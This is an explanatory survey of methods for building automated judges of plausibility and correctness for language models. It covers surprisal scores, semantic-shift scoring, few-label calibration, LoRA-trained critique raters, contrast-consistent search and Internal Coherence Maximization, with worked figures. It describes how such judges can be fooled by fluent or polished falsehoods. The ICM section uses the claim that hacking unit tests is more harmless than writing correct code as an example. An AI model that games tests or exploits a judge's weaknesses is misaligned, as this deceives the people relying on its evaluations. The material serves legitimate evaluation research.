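Low scores are ambiguous too. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared ungrammatical sentences with grammatical ones that were odd in meaning or in context. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is high for unlikely text. Sentences that were odd in meaning had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones, and those that were odd in context had about the same. A low probability is therefore not enough to tell whether a statement is absurd or just badly written. A judge that rejects everything below some probability may reject a reasonable claim because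 of its grammar.

### When one word changes the event

A single word can make an event much less plausible, or change nothing. ADEPT, a benchmark that Emami and colleagues released in 2021, tests this with 16,115 pairs of sentences that differ by one adjective. For example, adding "dead" to "A horse goes away" makes the event implausible. People labelled the effect of each adjective on a five-step scale from "impossible" through "equally likely" to "necessarily true". The raw likelihood a language model assigns to a sentence is badly suited to this task, because adding a word usually lowers it even when the event is just as plausible.

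Models trained for the task also do poorly, although their accuracy can look high. In *Modelling Adjectival Modification Effects on Semantic Plausibility*, Golub, Zywietz and Eichel (2025) reanalysed the benchmark. They dropped the two extreme labels, partly because about half of the pairs marked "impossible" were mislabelled, ungrammatical or nonsensical, and kept "less likely", "equally likely" and "more likely". A RoBERTa model trained on the remaining data was right 78.8% of the time, but a program that always answered "equally likely" would have scored 79.8%, because most adjectives don't change plausibility. With more balanced training data and equal numbers of each label in the test, the best models reached 61%, compared with 33% for guessing, so they had learned something about adjectives.

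An alternative to raw likelihood is to measure how much an added detail changes the meaning of a sentence. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, call their version ComPaSS. Suppose the question is what colour penguins are. The method compares "There is a penguin" with a version that adds "black" and another that adds "green". A model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the similarity between the two embeddings:

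$$\text{plausibility}(a) \propto \mathrm{sim}\left(\mathbf{r}_{\text{without } a},\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{with } a}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the added detail and $\mathbf{r}$ is an embedding. People usually leave out what everyone already knows, so a detail that readers would have assumed should barely move the embedding. "Black" moves it less than "green" and gets the higher score.

Cui and colleagues measured how well each method's ranking of candidate details matched a reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With a version of Qwen2 trained further to give similar texts similar embeddings, switching from likelihood to semantic shift raised agreement from 0.50 to 0.59 for object colours and from 0.33 to 0.48 for shapes. For materials it rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. On 55 open-ended everyday questions, it rose from 0.43 to 0.46, but the ordinary Qwen2 already reached 0.45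 using likelihood. Semantic shift seems most useful for visible properties. A model trained on captioned images did best on colours, at 0.63, and images show an object's colour even when people wouldn't bother to write it down.

Vera, the judge trained on seven million labelled statements, also scored 0.59 on that set of colours, so ComPaSS matched it there without training on any plausibility labels. But ComPaSS needs the tested detail to be specified, and for the open-ended questions GPT-4 had to write the sentences. Wording can probably fool it as well, because it rewards small shifts in the embedding, and adding an empty phrase such as "of course" should hardly shift the embedding at all.

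### Familiar falsehoods and surprising truths

None of these scores measures truth. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns against treating surprisal as a measure of what a model believes, because it measures only how probable tokens are in their context. That probability matches truth only to the extent that people tend to write true things, which leads to two lasting errors.

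Common misconceptions score too high. People who believe a false claim repeat it, and people who want to correct it often quote it first, so both make it more common in text. On the test of misconceptions from the previous section, the small Qwen model's average log-probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones only somewhat more often than chance.

Asking a model directly may reduce this error. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed 8% of a set of popular psychology myths when the prompt was neutral, and GPT-4o endorsed 24%, compared with 51% and 63% for people. The models evidently did not simply repeat common beliefs. But the study recorded their answers, not the probabilities they assigned to the myths, so a model that rejects a myth when asked could still give the sentence a high likelihood. The answers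 also changed with the attitude expressed in the prompt.

The other error is that surprising truths score too low, partly because many unusual possibilities split the probability between them. For example, a context might make it 80% likely that Mary dug a hole with something unusual and 20% likely that she used a shovel. If 40 unusual objects, including a fork, share the 80% equally, each gets 2%. The shovel is then ten times as probable as the fork, even though Mary probably used something unusual.

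*Unpredictable But Expected* found this pattern using contexts that lead readers to expect something unusual, such as a description of Mary as a surprising person. In such contexts, people tend to find the fork sentence easier to read than the shovel sentence. The context often raised the fork's probability for language models too, but on average the ordinary word remained more probable in all nine models and all four kinds of context. A judge that relies on likelihood would therefore prefer the shovel even when the fork fits the story better.

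Models that reason before giving a rating did better. GPT-5 and two Qwen models rated how well each ending fitted, from 0 to 100, and gave the fork the higher rating when the context explicitly described Mary as surprising. They did worse when the only hint was grammatical. "What she was digging a hole with was a" suggests to a reader that the tool is worth mentioning, but in 88% of the reasoning summaries for such sentences, the models concluded that the unusual object did not fit. For stories about dreams, where almost anything can happen, the figure was 57%.

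A truth's score doesn't depend only on how surprising it is, because some surprising facts are famous. Writers repeat the fact about Venus's long day because it surprises people, so it may be quite probable as text. An obscure discovery isn't repeated in this way. Reporting bias can also give a low likelihood to a truth that is too obvious to mention, such as that penguins are black.

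## How few human labels are enough to train a judge?

Two labels can be enough to set a usable threshold, a few hundred can greatly improve a strong model's ratings of arguments, and about a thousand can train a model to estimate whether an answer is correct. So few are enough because pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge a judge needs. The labels only have to determine which of the things the model represents should count towards the score, and set the scale. The weakness of a small set of labels is that it may fit more than one choice of what to count.

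### What the model has before anyone labels anything

Lepori and colleagues found directions in hidden states that separate probable events from impossible ones, and these directions form during pretraining. They tracked this in OLMo-2-7B, which has saved copies from different points in its training. Nonsense, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, became distinguishable first. Probable events then became distinguishable from impossible ones (chilling a drink with ice or with fire), then from improbable ones (ice or snow), and last, improbable events from impossible ones (snow or fire). The same order appeared when they compared small models with larger ones.

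The last of these distinctions is important for a plausibility judge, which should accept the snow and reject the fire. A small or briefly trained model may not have learned it yet, and a few labels are unlikely to teach it. A few labels should therefore work better with a strong model than with a weak one.

A method also needs fewer labels when it has fewer numbers to set, but it is then less able to correct the model's mistakes. A threshold is one number. A trained output layer has a few thousand, one for each number in the hidden state, and retraining the whole model adjusts millions or billions.

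### Two to fifty labels: one threshold

Lee and colleagues used human labels to set only one number. They computed the perplexity of each claim given its evidence, then used 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims to find the threshold between 0 and 1,000 that best separated Supported claims from Unsupported ones. For comparison, they used the same labels to fine-tune four pretrained models, which means they continued training all of each model's internal numbers on the new task.

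They tested both approaches on three sets of claims:

- Covid-Scientific has 172 claims about the disease, including myths such as that drinking bleach prevents it.
- Covid-Social has 340 claims that journalists had checked, many of them political.
- FEVER has 6,666 claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia.

Accuracy can mislead here, because 77% of the Covid-Social claims are Unsupported and a program that always gives that answer is right 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore relied more on macro-F1. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of claims given that label that deserve it, recall $R$ is the share of claims deserving the label that get it, and F1 combines the two:

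$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives accuracy followed by macro-F1, averaged over three random draws of labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a program that never uses one label scores badly. XLNet had the highest macro-F1 of the four fine-tuned models in six of the nine comparisons.

| Method | Labels | Covid-Scientific | Covid-Social | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
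| Always the commoner label | – | 58.7% / 37.0% | 77.4% / 43.6% | 50.0% / 33.3% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 2 | 66.8% / 64.4% | 62.6% / 53.6% | 61.9% / 57.5% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 10 | 73.0% / 68.6% | 71.2% / 55.1% | 62.8% / 57.0% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 50 | 74.7% / 73.8% | 73.6% / 59.9% | 67.5% / 64.7% |
| Fine-tuned XLNet | 2 | 51.5% / 48.5% | 57.7% / 44.4% | 49.4% / 44.7% |
| Fine-tuned XLNet | 10 | 49.7% / 42.4% | 59.7% / 39.5% | 49.4% / 44.7% |
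| Fine-tuned XLNet | 50 | 63.2% / 52.0% | 77.6% / 43.7% | 49.2% / 48.4% |

Fine-tuning learned almost nothing from so few examples, which isn't surprising when each model has more than 100 million numbers to adjust. The threshold did better from the start but was still a weak judge. On Covid-Social, its accuracy never reached that of the program that calls everything Unsupported, and even in its best result in the table, it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

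More labels could not have fixed most of those errors, because labels only set the threshold, while the pretrained model determines the ranking. A different model can change that ranking. With 50 labels, switching to the largest GPT-2 (about 1.5 billion parameters) raised accuracy on FEVER from 67.5% to 73.7%, though it did not help on Covid-Social. Removing the evidence lowered the largest model's FEVER accuracy to 56.7%, so its ranking depended heavily on the passage and not just on how familiar each claim sounded.

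The limit is clearest with negated claims. Lee and colleagues added a negated copy of every Covid-Scientific claim, so that "5G helps COVID-19 spread" also appeared as "5G does not help COVID-19 spread", with the opposite label. With two labels, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%. When a claim and its negation fall on the same side of the threshold, the judge gets exactly one of them right, so a judge that ignored negation would score 50%. GPT-2 did not ignore it, since the perplexities in a pair differed by 122 on average. But the judge gets both versions right only if the true one has the lower perplexity and the threshold falls between the two.

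### Twenty to 320 labels: stretching the scale

A slightly more flexible method corrects the ratings of an existing judge. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality but use the rating scale differently. From the judge's probabilities for each rating they work out a single number $z$ for each response. They then fit the chance that a person gives a rating of at least $k$:

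$$P(\text{human rating} \ge k) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\beta} - \alpha_k\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the judge's scores, and each cutoff $\alpha_k$ marks how good a response must be before people tend to give it that rating. A five-point scale has four cutoffs, so with $\beta$ there are only five numbers to estimate from the labels.

The test covered six judges and two collections of AI responses, one with human ratings of single responses and one with human choices between two. With 20 to 320 human labels, the corrected ratings were consistently more accurate and better calibrated than the raw ones. Putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

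Like temperature scaling of a single logit, this version of the method preserves the order of the responses, so it cannot correct a judge that ranks a polished but wrong response above a plain correct one. Maia Polo and colleagues can add terms for features such as length or bold text, but they note that these are hard to use when the training set is small. Twenty labels may show that a judge scores responses too high overall, but many more are needed to show that it overrates bold text in particular.

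### A few hundred expert ratings

Changing the order requires changing the model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does this with a few hundred labels. Its judge rates critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety, where labels are expensive. Questions in these fields often have no answer to look up, so the labels are an expert's ratings.

The ratings come from the collection described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). One argument in it is meant to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to the first critique, the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because a report of someone's belief is a factual claim, and the experts rated the critique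 at or near 0 out of 1. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the experts rated that one 0.95 or 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its "precision and clarity".

An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short example. At that pace, rating the 343 critiques used to train one of the judges would take about 29 to 86 hours, and longer critiques take more time.

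The model was Qwen 3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Instead of adjusting all of them, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's existing weights. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and $d$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a table with 5,000 rows and columns, that means 160,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

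The judge's score is the average over the digits 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities. Training could simply push that average towards the expert's rating, but very different sets of probabilities have the same average. Half the probability on 0 and half on 9 gives 4.5, and so does half on 4 and half on 5. The researchers therefore gave every digit its own target, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating $r$:

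$$q(k) = \frac{e^{-(k-r)^2/2\tau^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-r)^2/2\tau^2}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the model's probability for digit $k$, $\tau$ sets the width of the curve, and training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If the expert's rating is 7 and the width is one point, the target is 0.40 for 7, 0.24 each for 6 and 8, and 0.05 each for 5 and 9. A near miss adds little to the loss, since the expert might easily have given a 6 on another day.

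To measure the result, they checked whether the judge put critiques of the same position in the right order. If the expert rated critique $i$ above critique $j$, the error is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} r_i - r_j & \text{if the judge reverses the order} \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if the judge gives a tie} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reversing the order of two critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing two rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The final score averages these errors over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Random ratings scored about 0.173 on the 2025 version of the dataset.

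The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. Training lowered the error on the unseen critiques every time, closing about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In one of the five divisions they also trained for longer:

| Test critiques | Before training | 3 passes, 343 critiques | 12 passes, 262 critiques |
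|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run more than halved the error in English, even though it used 81 fewer critiques because the researchers had set some aside to monitor progress. In this case, too little training had limited the judge more than too few labels. After the longer run, the judge reproduced the expert's ratings of the critiques it had trained on almost perfectly. That often means a model has memorised its examples, but the judge also did better on new ones. However, the researchers ran the longer training on only one of the five divisions, so the figure of 0.0532 may be partly luck.

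### What changed in the trained judge

Much of the improvement was on bad critiques. In one test set, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less, a small sample of 58 written by a language model and 42 by people. Before training, the judge gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques (about 17) and 10% of the human-written ones (about 4). After training, it gave none of the 100 a score that high.

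One explanation is that the untrained judge mistook fluency or confidence for quality, and training reduced its reliance on them. The other is that the process for choosing model-written critiques partly favored bad ones that fool language models, although nobody chose them to fool this particular Qwen model. Cooper and colleagues had language models write many critiques, had the best available judges rate them, and kept many on which those judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly.

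To test whether the judge had only learned the style of its training critiques, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the test critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, which rules out the simplest worry, that the judge had memorised particular wordings. The test is weaker evidence that the judge doesn't rely on style in general, because the untrained model also rated the rewritten critiques nearly the same as the originals. Whatever led that model to overrate bad critiques may have survived the rewriting, and the researchers warn that a judge could rely on superficial cues that survive a paraphrase.

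Translation into Mandarin is a harsher test because it replaces every word. After the standard three passes, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on the translations in two of the five divisions. The longer run largely removed this problem in the one division where it was tried, with an error of 0.0547 in Mandarin and 0.0532 in English. A judge that relied on English phrasing would be very unlikely to get that result, but it could still be relying on length, structure, or a confident tone, all of which can survive translation.

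A small set of labels may also come from very few people. One researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques, and Cooper had rated all but 16. Relying on one rater makes the labels more uniform, which helps when there are few of them, but the judge also learns that person's standards.

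Other people largely share those standards. Four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them and resolved most of their large disagreements. The disagreements that remained included one over how compelling an appeal to intuition was. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the dataset's main score is 100 times the correlation between a model's ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. The dataset's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because human ratings are noisy.

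### A thousand graded answers

More labels make it possible to train a judge for a wide range of subjects. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had six models answer questions from 16 existing collections. Each answer got a label, correct or incorrect. A stronger language model did the grading by comparing answers with the known ones, so people had supplied the reference answers but not the verdicts. Kapoor and colleagues then trained each model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, in three ways:

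- A probe is a small network that reads the model's last hidden state and leaves the model unchanged.
- The second method adds a LoRA adapter, so that training can also change the hidden state.
- The third method uses an adapter as well, but puts the task to the model as a question with two possible answers, yes and no.

The test questions came from 57 school and university subjects. With multiple-choice answers, even the probe beat the untrained methods. When the models had to write their own answers, good results required both the adapter and the question. In that case, a small network could not read the information directly from the hidden state, so training had to change the model's representations as well as select from them.

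About 1,000 training examples were enough to beat the untrained methods and were almost as useful as 20,000. The smallest training set had 200 examples, and the benefit of each extra example shrank after about 5,000. The judges worked about equally well on the social sciences, which were almost absent from the training questions.

Training on few examples can damage a judge's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty for predictions far from the original model's. The penalty cut calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. It barely changed how well the judge ranked answers, with the chance that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one rising from 70.2% to 71.6%.

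A judge like this could succeed without assessing answers at all. If a model is usually wrong about organic chemistry, a judge can appear accurate by giving every organic chemistry answer a low score. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to guessing how often a friend makes mistakes in a foreign language by recognising the language, without understanding a word. To test for it, they trained a judge on the same questions and labels but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. This judge did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The latter had therefore learned something about whether answers fit their questions, but a good part of its success could have come from recognising the topic.

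A judge based on Mistral 7B was better at spotting LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes than one based on LLaMA-2 7B itself, so the knowledge the judge used wasn't specific to the model being judged. A developer could therefore train one judge based on a strong model and use it to check several others.

A newer method gets better results from the same number of labels by training in two stages. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer each of more than 560,000 questions 20 times and measured how often those answers agreed with its main answer. They trained the model to predict this agreement from the question alone, which requires no correctness labels. They then used 1,000 graded questions to adjust the prediction towards how often the model was right. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B and give the chance that a question it answered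 correctly received higher confidence than one it got wrong, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Training | Graded questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0 | 71.2% |
| Grades only | 1,000 | 73.4% |
| Agreement, then grades | 1,000 | 84.4% |
| Grades only | about 560,000 | 86.2% |

The two-step method came within two points of a judge that used hundreds of times as many labels. This strongly supports the idea that labels mostly adjust something the model already has, though using so few labels required generating more than ten million answers.

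Sometimes, however, the adjustment makes a large difference. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the judge trained on agreement alone scored 54.4%, barely better than guessing, and the 1,000 grades raised the score to 82.1%. Agreement alone can mislead because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. As in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, part of the gain may come from learning which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong.

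### Seven million converted statements

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach with Vera, their judge of common-sense statements, training it on about seven million labels in two stages. The first stage used about six million statements from two collections of general knowledge, whose false statements came from automatic swaps and were often easy to spot. The second used a more reliable group of about 400,000 statements from 19 sets of quiz questions. For some of these questions, they also had a small language model suggest 50 answers and turned the three least likely into extra false statements.

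Training combined three losses. The first treats each statement separately. If $s$ is Vera's score and the label $y$ is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}} = -y \log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

Giving a correct statement a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and giving it 0.1 costs about 2.3. The second loss compares statements made from the same question, exactly one of which is correct:

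$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mc}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{*}}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

Here $z_*$ is the logit of the correct statement, and the sum covers all the statements in the group. Adding the same amount to every logit in a group leaves this loss unchanged. The statements share most of their words, so Vera can reduce the loss only by using what differs between them, which is usually the answer.

The third loss works on the hidden states and pulls statements with the same label together:

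$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{same label}} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \text{all others}} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_k)/\tau}}$$

The cosine measures how closely two hidden states point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Removing this loss made Vera perform worse mainly on tests unlike its training data, while removing the first stage of training made it perform worse on all the tests.

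Vera was right 85.5% of the time on tests whose training questions it had seen, 81.7% on new tests of a similar kind, and 83.4% on new tests that were less similar. Flan-T5, the best existing model, scored 79.5%, 77.6%, and 78.9%, even though it has about 11 billion parameters and Vera has about 5 billion, so the labels helped. But T5, the model underneath Vera, is old and far weaker than Qwen 3.6-27B, and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task with the same model. These results therefore don't show that common sense needs seven million labels and philosophy needs 300.

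Liu and colleagues also collected 27 common-sense errors that people had reported from ChatGPT and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 20 of the errors and wrongly flagged 2 of the corrections, which gives a recall of 74% and a precision of 91%.

In two of its mistakes, Vera scored a false sentence containing "possible" above the true version containing "impossible". It gave 0.80 to "It is possible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle" and 0.28 to the same sentence with "impossible". It made the same mistake on whether a lunar eclipse can occur the day after a solar one. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Liu and colleagues' warning that Vera is not very robust to negation, and they suggest that even after training on seven million labels, Vera did not fully separate content from wording.

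### What few labels cannot settle

The trouble with a small sample is not just that it is small. Suppose a judge's logit depends on two features of a statement, its content $c$ and its style $s$, each of which is $+1$ if good and $-1$ if bad:

$$z = a\,c + b\,s$$

Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. If every well-written statement in the sample is right and every badly written one is wrong, then $c = s$ throughout and the logit is $(a + b)\,c$, so only the sum of the weights affects the fit. A judge that rewards only content ($a = 3$, $b = 0$) then gives each statement in the sample the same score as a judge that rewards only style ($a = 0$, $b = 3$).

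The two judges give opposite verdicts on a polished falsehood, where $c = -1$ and $s = +1$. The first judge's logit is $-3$, which gives a score of about 0.05, and the second's is $+3$, which gives about 0.95. The labels give no reason to prefer either judge, and collecting ten times as many of the same kind would not help.

In practice the two features rarely match perfectly. Suppose they agree in 95% of 300 examples. Only the other 15 examples can then distinguish the two judges, and a few wrong labels among them could make the choice unclear. An ordinary test with examples from the same source would also miss the problem, because the judge that looks only at style would get about 95% of them right, which most people would consider excellent. Small test sets also measure accuracy imprecisely, but that is a separate problem.

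When several features fit the labels equally well, the model and its training determine which one the judge uses. Training tends to favor whichever feature lowers the loss fastest, and pretraining has made many features available, including plausibility and fluency. A strong model may well settle on plausibility, but the labels don't guarantee it.

The conceptual-reasoning data has this weakness. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves, in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a judge could do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. The trained Qwen judge stopped giving high scores to bad model-written critiques, but so would a judge that had only learned to mark down model-written prose. The Qwen judge also stopped giving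 high scores to bad critiques that people had written, so a bias against model-written prose cannot fully explain the change. Checking whether it still gives high scores to good model-written critiques would be a more direct test.

The most informative labels are for texts whose style suggests a different score from the one their content deserves, or for texts that differ in content but hardly at all in style. The two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia nearly fit the second case. They open with the same words, make the same kind of objection in the same tone, and differ mainly in which premise they object to, yet one deserves a score near 0 and the other a score near 1. The match is imperfect because the good critique is longer.

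## Can a model's own coherence replace human labels?

On some standard tests, a model trained on labels it generated itself is about as accurate as one trained on correct labels. The method searches for a coherent set of labels, meaning labels that fit together according to the model. It works when the distinction people want is the most *salient* one, which the model uses most readily to separate the examples. When another distinction is more salient, such as whether a professor agrees with an answer, the labels can be just as coherent but track that distinction instead.

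### The predecessor: contrast-consistent search

An early version of the idea relied on negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is right. They then trained a probe on the model's hidden states to give the texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimises this loss:

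$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Neither term uses a label. The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the other term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

Averaged over five models, the probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and balancing its answers evenly between the two options. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The 71.2% still depended on some outside help, because the loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, and Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

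Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ gives

$$\left[h - h\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

which is the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that training will settle on an irrelevant property, so they tested that too. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and many probes separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion and not the review's.

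### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a stricter test called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It requires each label to be predictable from all the others. To measure this *mutual predictability*, they put every labelled example except one into the model's prompt and record the probability the model gives to the missing label. They repeat this for each example and add up the logarithms:

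$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i} \log p\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its label, and $D$ is the whole labelled set. Random labels score badly because they follow no pattern. Labels that follow a concept the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, score well.

Calling every statement true also makes the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for logical inconsistency:

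$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The function $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't, and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. People write the rules for $c$, but the rules are simple. For example, two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

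Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests check whether a program works, and hacking them means getting the program to pass without fixing it. The four claims can be labeled true or false in 16 ways. The table shows the scores of four of these labelings with $\alpha = 1$, using invented probabilities for each label given the other three.

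| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | −3.12 | 0 | −3.12 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The all-true set is the most predictable, but it contains two contradictions, and the double sum counts each of them twice. The set in the third row obeys the rules but follows no single idea of harm, since it ranks honesty above lying but hacking above correct code. The set in the second row is the best set with every label reversed, so it is just as orderly, and it scores lower only because the model's predictions reflect the meaning of "harmless".

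In their experiments, Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which makes contradictions count for much less. At that setting, the all-true set in the table would score higher, at −14.3 against −21.1. This helps explain why they found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in the labels, and why the search also repairs them directly.

With thousands of statements, no computer can try every set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

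1. Give random labels to about eight examples and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far. The search can also return to an example that already has a label.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways to label that pair and choose the one with the highest $U$.
4. Work out the change in the score, $\Delta$. Keep the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive, and otherwise keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. Then return to step 2.

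The number $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks, so the search becomes less likely to accept changes that lower $U$. It has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers $U$ by 5 in the first round and a 2% chance after 1,000 rounds.

The repair in step 3 keeps early mistakes from blocking correct labels. Suppose claim 1, about lying, started with the random label "True". The model may still rate "True" as the most likely label for claim 2, which contradicts claim 1. The repair then compares "True, False" with "False, True" for the pair and can correct the old label instead of rejecting the new one. Even when Wen and colleagues started with only wrong labels, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

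### How close it comes to human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on new examples. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between about 48% and 60%.

| Test | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
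| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

In the bottom row, ICM beat human labels, but each of those training labels came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. The human labels were therefore fairly noisy, and easier to beat than labels from careful experts would be.

The score on misconceptions is probably too high. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain that the consistency rule for this test used the correct labels. One question asks for Europe's biggest city that isn't a national capital, and the dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong. The rule required all four answers to have the same label, so a model that rejected London automatically got the other three right. But removing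 the rule made the results only moderately worse, so this use of the correct labels cannot account for most of the gain.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant in this way. They used Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model to label 5,000 pairs of responses with a faster variant of ICM, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on part of the data and relabels the rest. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model, built from Claude 4 Opus, so any errors in that model affect the comparison.

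The reward models themselves were less evenly matched. With 5,000 pairs each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models scored close to chance.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, to show where the method must fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model can surely detect the word, but its concept of a good poem doesn't include this preference, which human labels would have supplied.

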